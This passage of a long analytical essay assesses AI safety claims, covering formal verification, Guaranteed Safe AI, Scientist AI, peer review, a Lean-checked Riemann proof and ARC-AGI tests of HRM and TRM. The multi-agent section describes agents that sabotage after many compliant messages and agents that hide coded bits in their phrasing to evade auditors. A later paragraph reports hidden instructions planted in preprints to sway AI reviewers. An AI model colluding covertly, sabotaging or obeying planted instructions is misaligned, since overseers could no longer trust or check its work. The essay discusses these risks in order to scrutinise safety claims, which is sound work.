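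The more original part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Let P be a safety property, and suppose that a fixed rule turns each version of a system into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a certain class of rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its rewrite both satisfy P or both violate it. The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system already *known* to satisfy P will still satisfy it after the next rewrite.

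This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In it, P is the property of giving an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that answers only when the input is 0. After one rewrite, no program satisfies P. A system known to satisfy P now will therefore always lose it, and an algorithm that always predicts this is never wrong. The undecidable question in this example is whether an arbitrary program satisfies P to begin with, which is already undecidable by Rice's theorem.

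The conclusion does hold for some rules of self-modification, which make the future unpredictable even for a system that is safe today. Suppose P is the same and the new version answers an input *n* only if the old version never answered 0 for any input up to *n*. The old version could be a program that answers every input, and answers 0 for input *n* exactly when some other program has finished within *n* steps. Predicting whether the new version keeps P then means solving the halting problem. A developer can respond by choosing a different rule.

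Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But a heating controller could invent a new schedule every day, forever, while one fixed line of code caps the temperature at 60 degrees. If the controller can't alter or bypass that line, an engineer can prove on the first day that every future version will respect the cap. The paper allows for such restrictions but treats systems that have them as outside the theorem. Under the paper's definition, a system is general only if it can rewrite itself without restriction, so part of the conflict between generality and safety comes from that definition. Most people would call a system general if it could do every human job, even if it couldn't edit its own safety limits.

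The paper's last main theorem is that any "bounded" verifier can be fooled. The paper defines a bounded verifier as one that only observes a system's behavior on finitely many inputs, so the theorem is a rigorous form of the familiar point that tests can't cover everything. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads the code can prove something about all inputs in finite time without inspecting each one, just as a person can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without checking every pair.

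*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), another preprint with sweeping conclusions, calls interpretability research "self-defeating" and automated safety verification impossible, and says that no computational approach can get around the problem. However, universal approximation is the ability of a *family* of neural networks to imitate almost any function, given enough size, whereas a verifier examines one trained network with fixed weights. A useful test of any such theorem is whether it would also rule out proofs that already exist for particular networks and programs.

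### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the opposite end. Their position paper describes what a developer would need in order to give a numerical guarantee of safety. There are three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
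- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The world model is necessary because safety depends on the consequences of a system's outputs. Without one, an engineer could prove that a drug-design system never outputs a molecule from a certain list, but could prove nothing about whether the molecules it does output are poisonous.

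For a self-driving car, the specification might be a rulebook, and the world model might be a set of traffic scenarios with descriptions of how other road users behave. The car would also carry monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system when they don't. Other examples in the paper are much more modest, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

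People can accept a proof without trusting, or even understanding, the AI that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to confirming that it is a needle, which is far easier. Mathematicians who use proof-checking software already know that a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on endlessly. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be small, doesn't modify itself, and leaves the difficult work to the system submitted for approval.

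The framework also makes it easy to see what is missing from a company's design. iQ's white paper doesn't list any forbidden outcomes, so a verifier would have no specification to check the system against. Integral AI's chief executive has described a world model that the system learns for itself, and a goal of increasing human freedom, which could be the start of a specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide, and a simulator that is learned from data and can't be inspected reaches only level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to have audited the whole model.

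### Is the world model good enough?

A valid proof of safety can still fail in practice if it relies on an inaccurate model of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises this objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that advocates of guaranteed safety haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since they now have to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

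Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. The formula accounts for modelling error, but it also shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. If the chance of a modelling error is one in a million per step and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability is about 92% after a day but only about 7% after 30 days. The system might do much better, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

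They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI would need to understand only one workable way to cause harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The AI's world model might also be in a form that no person could audit.

Their third reply is the best one. Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then debate each assumption and check whether it holds while the system runs.

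A model doesn't need to be accurate in every detail, as long as its errors are on the side of caution. For example, engineers can prove that a car won't hit a pedestrian without predicting where the pedestrian will walk. They can assume that the pedestrian might go in any direction at up to running speed, and prove that the car stops in time in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way.

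A cautious model is much harder to produce for an AI that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce one of human psychology. If the model assumes that a reader might do anything after reading a message, no message counts as safe, so the AI can never speak. If it assumes that readers will react within normal limits, a very persuasive AI might find a message that pushes them outside those limits. This is a serious problem for a superintelligence, whose main effects on the world might well come from what it tells people.

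The specification has a similar gap. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can stop tracking what it was meant to measure once a capable system optimises for it. They also offer an encouraging comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is limited because a powerful AI, unlike a bridge, might search for gaps in its engineers' definitions.

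Critics and supporters of formal verification for AI safety agree on more than their debate suggests. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. A supporter who replied accepted most of his specific points, but expected both AI and its adversaries to change so much that formal methods would become worth the effort. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they defend feasibility and frontier AI when they explain why the work matters. This complaint suggests asking any company that advertises provable safety whether its proof covers the dangers people are worried about.

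### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these ideas to a single design, "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, giving each answer a probability. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that chance was too high.

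The guardrail would need a very strict limit on the probability of harm. If it let through any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that took a million actions a day could cause up to about 100 harmful events a day. Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter for the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the estimates would improve with more computation, which should bring the system closer to the training objective's single best solution. They contrast this with evidence that current models can become more deceptive when trained with more computation. They also worry that a prediction could influence the event it predicts, such as an election. To avoid that, people could ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist.

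Like Kaplan, they call their system safe "by design", but they present it as a research plan and discuss several ways it could fail. Training resources are finite, so a real system would only approximate the ideal one. It might be hard to get the system to report what it has actually learned, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Unintended goal-seeking behaviour might also emerge, and the paper proposes several measures to prevent this.

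The first of these problems seems the most important. A single best solution is reassuring only if the trained system ends up close to it in the cases that matter, and there is little data on catastrophes because they are rare. A system could be nearly perfect on average and still be badly wrong about them. Researchers could test for this by training a small version on simulated worlds whose true probabilities they know, then measuring whether its errors on rare disasters shrink as they add computation.

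### Opaque agents with visible messages

Kaplan's idea that a network can be transparent even if its agents are black boxes has some merit. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even though nobody can formally define what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly. A network of opaque agents could likewise have provable properties. For example, if every payment has to pass through a gateway that requires two human approvals for anything above $10,000, an engineer can prove that no agent can make such a payment alone, regardless of its internal reasoning.

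A proof of this kind covers only what passes through the gateway. It does not establish whether two people should have approved the payment, which depends on what the money buys. To show that the whole network is safe, iQ would have to state the outcomes it excludes, show how the rules for messages prevent them, and rule out effects that bypass the messages.

A log of past messages also can't show whether an agent is waiting to misbehave. Suppose one agent always follows its instructions, while another does the same for 999 messages and sabotages the work on the thousandth. Their logs are identical until then, so no method that reads only the logs can tell them apart.

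The messages themselves can also carry hidden information. Suppose an agent can phrase each message in eight equally natural ways. Two agents that have agreed on a code beforehand can use the choice of phrasing to send three hidden bits per message, since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. After 1,000 ordinary-looking messages they have exchanged 3,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph, and an auditor could read every word without noticing the code. iQ could reduce this risk by forcing messages into a rigid format, or by having other software rephrase them, but the agents would then lose some of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

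### Does a group always outperform its members?

Simple arithmetic can test Kaplan's claim that the network will always be more intelligent than any of its components. Take a vote among three agents on a question with two possible answers. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)

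For *p* = 0.9 this gives 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% for each member to 2.8% for the group. This is a small case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and it gives a reason to think that groups can be wiser than individuals. But the result depends on the assumptions.

| Three voters | Majority is right | Best member is right |
|---|---|---|
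| Each right 90% of the time, independent errors | 97.2% | 90% |
| Each right 90% of the time, all errors shared | 90% | 90% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 35.2% | 40% |
| One right 99% and two right 70% of the time, independent errors | 90.6% | 99% |

If the agents share all their errors, they always vote together, and the second and third votes add nothing. Real agents fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement, and only measurement can show where.

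Independence doesn't help if the agents are usually wrong. If three agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right less often than a single agent. Adding more such agents lowers the accuracy further, to about 2% with 101 of them. Agents might well be worse than chance on questions designed to mislead them, or on unfamiliar problems where the obvious answer is wrong. A superintelligence would face many unfamiliar problems.

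The last row of the table is the most damaging to the claim. All three agents are better than chance and their errors are independent, but the group is much less reliable than its best member, because the two weaker agents can outvote it. Kaplan could sensibly reply that a good network would give more weight to better agents. That would make the network at most as reliable as its best member, because the best possible weighting in this example always follows that agent.

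Weighting also requires identifying the strongest agent. The network can do this from track records when the answers eventually become known, as they do for stock forecasts. It has much less evidence when the question is whether an untried plan would be safe. And when participants vote on the network's ethics, there may be no agreed right answer, so Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect a larger vote to produce a better one.

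## What peer review can and cannot check

Most readers can't check a proof about self-modifying programs or judge whether a voting system would still work with a million software agents. Journals and conferences ask specialists to do this, and a company whose paper is accepted can call its work peer-reviewed. iQ Company can say this of a chapter Kaplan published in 2025. How much peer review supports a safety claim depends on what the reviewers were given and what they checked.

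### What a reviewer does

A reviewer for a machine-learning conference receives a paper of about ten pages, often with an appendix and sometimes with code. Most reviewers are unpaid, have several papers to read within a few weeks, and spend a few hours on each. They judge whether the work is new, clear, important and well supported, and write comments that the authors can usually answer. A more senior researcher then recommends whether to accept the paper. Reviewers seldom run the code, and nobody expects them to repeat an experiment that took a month on hundreds of chips.

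Acceptance means that a few specialists thought a paper worth publishing, not that they verified its result. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's result wrong, but anyone can check one in a minute, and several reviewers had read each of these papers before NeurIPS accepted it.

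Reviewers miss substantive errors too. In one test, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to the journal's reviewers. Those who replied found two on average, and 16% found none.

Suppose a paper has eight flaws, and each reviewer has an independent one in four chance of finding each one. The probability that three reviewers all miss a given flaw is (3/4)<sup>3</sup>, or about 42%. On average they would find four or five of the eight, which is usually enough for an editor to see that the paper is weak, but they would find all eight only about 1% of the time. A safety design can fail because of a single flaw, so a review that catches half the flaws provides little assurance.

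### How far reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions, a tenth of the total, to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Because both committees rejected most papers, this meant that each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Their agreement was only modestly better than chance, since two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

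The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and researchers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but its decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, later compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citations. The scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but they did predict citations among rejected papers that were published elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

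So an accepted paper about a safety design is probably not plainly bad, but a rejected one may still be right. Neither experiment measured whether the papers were correct, and two committees can both accept a paper that is wrong.

### Overload and AI-written reviews

NeurIPS received about 1,700 submissions in 2014 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Experienced reviewers are scarce, and some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, another seller of detection software, examined about 75,800 reviews written for ICLR 2026, a conference of similar standing, and classed 21% as entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes and Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but even if only half of the reviews it flagged were AI-written, that would be nearly 8,000.

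AI can also improve reviews. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, AI software pointed out vague or mistaken comments in reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. Replacing reviewers with AI is riskier, because three reviews from the same model may all repeat the same opinion.

Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found preprints from 14 institutions that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The same trick might work on the agents in iQ's network that check other agents' messages.

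Specialist outlets benefit from editors and reviewers who know the subject, though some of these outlets are also experimenting with AI. The journal *SuperIntelligence – Robotics – Safety and Alignment* has published AI-generated reviews of key papers, which could be useful commentaries for readers who know that a model wrote them. Before relying on such reviews to decide what to publish, an editor should plant flaws in some papers and count how many the model finds, as Godlee's team did with human reviewers.

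### Kaplan's conference chapter

Kaplan's "Designing Safe SuperIntelligence" (pp. 325–334) appears in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of the AGI-25 conference held in Reykjavik in August 2025, edited by Iklé, Kolonin and Bennett (2025). The proceedings contain 72 full papers chosen from 179 submissions, an acceptance rate of 40%, compared with about 25% at NeurIPS the same year.

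The AGI Society's call for papers, *The 18th Annual AGI Conference*, limited regular papers to ten pages and required them to present new results or describe new research ideas "rigorously", so an author could get a design accepted without having built anything. Authors could link to code but didn't have to. The organisers planned double-blind review, so authors and reviewers wouldn't know each other's names.

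Double-blind review keeps reviewers from favoring famous authors over unknown ones. Kaplan's reviewers were not supposed to know that he had published research on human insight with the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, research that iQ Company lists on its website's research page. But anonymity also hides commercial interests. A reviewer who didn't know Kaplan's name couldn't know that his company sells consulting on designs like the one in the paper.

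Ten pages are enough to explain an idea, compare it with its rivals and defend one claim properly. Kaplan could have used them, for example, to describe a network of ten agents, one of them planted to misbehave, and report how often the others stopped it. Ten pages aren't enough to specify a voting system, identity checks, monitoring and a way of settling conflicts between values. iQ's three main patent applications are together more than 50 times as long as the chapter.

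In the white paper, Kaplan referred readers to one of those applications for the safety features, but the AGI Society told authors not to leave details to documents that reviewers didn't have. Even if the reviewers could have found the application, few would have read it, so they most likely judged the design on the chapter alone.

Springer sells the proceedings, and without the chapter's full text a reader can't tell which of the white paper's claims Kaplan repeated, dropped or supported with new evidence. The most important claim to look for is that the design stays safe when people can no longer keep pace. If the chapter repeats it without listing the harms the claim excludes, peer review hasn't made it any easier to test. If Kaplan left it out, the white paper's strongest claim has had no review. The claim "world's safest" has also had no review, because iQ makes it on its website and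 conference reviewers don't review websites.

### What mathematicians can check by machine

Companies also announce mathematical results before anyone has reviewed them. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) object to results that appear in press releases and blog posts, often without the information needed to evaluate them. They write that such announcements "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

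In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found solutions that others had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. A program that checked the logic of the ten solutions would not have caught this mistake. Catching it required someone who knew the field, and peer review is meant to provide such a person.

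On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, made a much larger claim. He announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

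No team of reviewers could have read the code, but computers checked it within a day. According to Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers did this in four steps:

- They confirmed that the hypothesis itself was stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
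- Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last step guards against bugs in the checking program itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, but a second checker, written by different people in a different language, is unlikely to share them.

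A separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein ran it with Anthropic's Claude Code but published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. People are also still far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove. OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow had been checked less thoroughly at the time. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude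 helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought it looked correct but had not fully vetted it.

Kaplan's chapter has passed peer review but has not been verified. Alpöge announced his proof on his own website before any review, a practice that Alper and colleagues dislike. The proof has still not been peer reviewed, but it has been verified, because he released all of it for outsiders to check. Integral AI also announced its model before any review, but gave outsiders nothing to check. For readers who want to know whether a claim is true, what the company releases matters more than where it announces the claim.

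A design's safety can't be checked in the same way, because nobody has an agreed statement of what it means for a network of agents to be safe. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it, and the people who wrote it into Mathlib were not trying to get a particular proof accepted. Even in mathematics, Alper and colleagues warn, people can introduce errors when they translate ideas into code. Safety researchers could still borrow part of the method by having specialists with no stake in iQ write down the harms a safe network must prevent before reading the design, so that the company couldn't choose a definition its network happens to meet.

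### What reviewing a safety design would require

Keivan Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, proposes stricter rules for AI safety research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie argues that ordinary machine-learning research rewards good average performance, whereas a safety claim is about the worst case. The rules are meant to let others inspect and challenge the evidence for a safety claim, but they don't certify any system as safe.

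To support the case for such a code, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result. Navaie calls this an indicative pilot because it was small and only one person coded the papers. The measure also misses replications published after the paper itself, so a low score was likely even if replication were common. Searching for later work that tested each paper would give a fairer figure.

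An adequate review of a design like iQ's would have to start with a *threat model*, a statement of who or what might cause harm and what they can do. A threat model for iQ's network might include a person who controls a thousand agents, two agents that share a secret code, and one agent far more capable than the rest. Without a threat model, the company can answer any successful attack by saying the design was never meant to withstand it.

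The designer would also have to make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. "The network polices bad agents" is too vague to review. If the designer claimed instead that the other agents still block at least 99% of forbidden payments when up to 10% of the agents conspire, a reviewer could look for a counterexample or ask for a simulation.

To find a counterexample, reviewers need the full specification, including the voting rule and everything the monitors check. A company may not want to publish all of this. Navaie suggests letting vetted reviewers see sensitive material under agreed terms, while a public log records what the company has withheld, why, and when it will reconsider. A committee that includes outsiders would approve each restriction, so that the company couldn't hide a weakness by calling it dangerous information.

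The reviewers should come from several fields, because people in different fields are trained to notice different flaws. An elections specialist would ask what stops someone from copying voters. A security engineer would look for ways to bypass the log, and a machine-learning researcher would ask how many agents run on the same underlying model. A conference on AGI might not assign reviewers from all three fields to one paper.

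At least one reviewer should be paid to break the design, with a fee for each serious flaw found. An ordinary reviewer who has found nothing wrong after three hours has little reason to continue, but the fee gives someone a reason to keep looking for three weeks. The company shouldn't choose this person, since it would be tempted to pick someone lenient. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for this kind of work. Each report would have to state the threat model, the limits on the attacker and what counted as success, so that readers could judge how hard the attacker had tried.

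Finally, the reviewers' reports should be public. ICLR already publishes its reviews, which allowed Pangram to study them. Readers could then see whether any reviewer had questioned a design's central claim and how its author replied.

Navaie's own paper shows why this would help. Navaie thanks an editor and anonymous reviewers for detailed comments. The paper includes a table scoring eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group. But the table gives averages of 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 for the four groups. A score of 1 can mean strong internal checks without independent ones, so the broader point may still hold, but the sentence is wrong. Readers can't tell whether a reviewer noticed the error.

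### Delay and the danger of shutting people out

Review this thorough would be slow and expensive. At ten pages an hour, reading the 545 pages of iQ's three main patent applications would take about 55 hours. Four reviewers at $150 an hour would cost roughly $33,000, before any of them tried to break the design. Integral AI could afford that from the money it has raised, but an independent researcher like Weibing Wang might not be able to. The models a design depends on might also be out of date by the time the reviewers finished.

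Navaie accepts much of this objection. The extra work could entrench companies that already have computing power and staff, and exclude researchers who have neither. A laboratory that adopted the rules alone would also take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie suggests that conferences require everyone who makes a strong safety claim to carry out the checks, and that funders give outsiders computing credits and pay for replications. No conference or funder has yet tested whether the rules improve research, and Navaie describes them as a proposal that still needs to be tested.

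The most useful part of Navaie's answer is to require more of authors who make stronger claims. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, list what is uncertain and declare any financial interest, which might take an afternoon. Authors would need independent testing only if they claimed that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, Kaplan could publish his network as an idea with little extra work, but he would need much stronger evidence to say that it can deliver safe superintelligence today.

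A common fund for reviews would help authors without money, but its managers would have to choose which designs to review, and they might favour people they had heard of. Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose which strong safety claims undergo independent verification. If the fund chose designs the same way, an unknown author would have the same chance of a serious review as a famous one.

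## Independent tests of released systems

Once a developer releases a system, outsiders can run it rather than only read its design. Researchers who ran Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) confirmed most of its reported score but not the company's explanation for it.

### HRM on hidden puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule, such as "slide every red shape to the left edge", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts to get every square right. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, publishes some of the puzzles and keeps others hidden.

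Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 (41% according to ARC Prize). Two far larger models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, scored 34.5% and 21.2%. Wang and colleagues credited HRM's structure, which is loosely based on the brain. A slow module plans while a fast module works out the details, updating several times for each update of the slow one. Sapient's chief executive, Guan Wang, predicted in a press release on ACN Newswire that the model would "reach, then surpass, human intelligence".

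ARC Prize tested HRM on 100 hidden puzzles and reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) that the model solved 32% of them. ARC Prize expected some drop from the score on the public puzzles, and considered this one on the high side of normal. If Sapient had fitted the model too closely to the public puzzles, the score might have fallen to 10% or less. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 42%.

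HRM did much worse on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it solved 2% of 120 hidden puzzles. ARC Prize did not consider this meaningful progress. Sapient had reported 5% on the public puzzles, and *DeepLoop* (2026) got 5.00% when it reran the company's released model on them. This suggests that Sapient measured its score correctly, but a rerun on the same puzzles can't show how well HRM would do on new ones.

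HRM learns from a puzzle's example pairs during training and doesn't take them as input when it answers. ARC Prize therefore had to train the model on the hidden puzzles' examples before asking for the answers, which took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50 for ARC-AGI-1. This isn't cheating, since the training data doesn't include the answers the model has to produce. However, ARC Prize verified a training method, not a finished model that can attempt any new puzzle without more training.

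### Which parts produced the score

ARC Prize then changed parts of the recipe and measured the effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Comes within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | Adds 13 points |
| Allow eight passes at the answer instead of one | Doubles the score |
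| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles and leave out 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

A transformer is the standard kind of network behind today's language models. ARC Prize didn't tune the transformer's settings, so the 5-point gap might shrink with tuning. The two networks scored about the same when each had only one pass at a puzzle. HRM did better with more passes, though its lead narrowed as the number of passes grew. HRM also uses more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may account for some of its lead.

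Repeated passes mattered much more. After each pass, HRM either stops or feeds its draft answer back in for another pass. Most of the benefit comes from using repeated passes during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and tested it with only one, and it still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

This probably explains why Sapient's own comparison favored its architecture so strongly. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM more than doubled the score of a transformer in the same training set-up. But they had added both the two-module hierarchy and the mechanism that decides how many passes to make. ARC Prize tested these separately and found that extra passes alone could double the score. Sapient's measurement may well be right, but it can't show that the hierarchy was responsible for the gain.

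HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%, when it was trained only on the evaluation puzzles, so it gained relatively little from practising on other puzzles. It mostly learned each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples. Even in this test, the model could have applied what it learned from one evaluation puzzle to another. A stricter test would train a separate copy on each puzzle. ARC Prize didn't have time to run it, but guessed that the score would fall to about 21%, the score of an earlier method by Liao and Gu that learned each puzzle from scratch.

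The researcher who led this analysis works at Ndea, an AI company that ARC Prize's two founders also started. Ndea has its own approach to general intelligence, so readers might reasonably discount ARC Prize's guess that HRM's approach won't generalise. The measurements are harder to dismiss, because ARC Prize published its code and a group at MIT reached a similar result. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the fast module's layers. The simpler model matched or slightly outperformed the original, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

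Three months after ARC Prize published this analysis, Chen told Roytburg that the architecture alone had given the model its depth. The change in architecture added about 5 points on ARC-AGI-1. The hierarchy might matter more for very hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, which HRM also solves but ARC Prize's ablations didn't cover.

### What happens when the identifier is wrong

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which a Samsung researcher published in October 2025, replaces HRM's two modules with one network. It has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, but its reported scores were higher, at 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. This is further evidence that the hierarchy wasn't necessary.

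In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a version of TRM that ARC Prize had released publicly. They first measured how much voting adds to its score. TRM normally answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, in which the grid may be rotated or have its colours swapped, then reverses the alterations in its answers and submits the most common one. With voting, TRM solved 40% of the 400 public puzzles. With a single attempt at each unaltered puzzle, it solved 29.25%, or 43 fewer puzzles.

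Like HRM, TRM receives a new grid and a code identifying the puzzle the grid belongs to. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct code with a blank or random one, TRM's score fell from 40% to zero.

This result follows from TRM's design. The model doesn't receive the example pairs when it answers, so only the code indicates which rule to apply. This version of TRM can't be expected to solve an unfamiliar puzzle without being trained again, but the result doesn't mean that it memorised the answers.

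ARC Prize found the same limitation in HRM and asked its developers about it. They replied that earlier versions had read the example pairs directly, which worked well with more training data, but that identifiers worked much better on the small ARC-AGI set. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation. Either way, the released model falls well short of what most people mean by general intelligence, since a person can try to solve a new puzzle straight away.

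Roye-Azar and colleagues also scored the model's answer after each step of its internal loop. The score was 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after the fourth, so the later steps added little to it at test time. They studied only one version of TRM, with four steps instead of the six in its strongest form, and they limit their conclusions to that version.

Repeated refinement, a part of the system that Sapient's paper barely discussed, has held up better than the brain-inspired hierarchy. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which reviews later work, concludes that reusing the same layers many times helps with abstract puzzles, but warns that voting, identifiers and altered copies can materially change a score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the refinement loop the central theme of progress in 2025.

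### Sapient's later evidence

Sapient does not appear to have published a direct reply to ARC Prize's analysis. Its most relevant later work is a language model with one billion parameters. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this model with several rivals trained using about the same amount of computation, which is a fairer comparison than the one in the original paper. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2%, compared with 77.0% for a larger transformer and 79.9% for RINS, another design that reuses its layers.

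The new paper also separates the effect of the architecture from the effects of two other changes. An ordinary transformer scored 38.2% on DROP. Training it to predict only the answers, not the questions, raised this to 54.2%. Letting it read each question in both directions raised it to 75.3%, and switching to HRM's architecture added another 7 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the training and reading changes added about 13 points and the architecture about 8.

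Sapient now has better evidence that its architecture helps, although the other changes helped more. The tests concern language, so they don't overturn ARC Prize's findings on puzzles. Sapient ran all the tests itself and reported scores from a single trained model. Training that model again with a different random starting point would show how much of a lead of two or three points is luck. Sapient has released the code and says training costs about $1,500, so a university group could afford to do this.

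### Reflection 70B and the problem of identity

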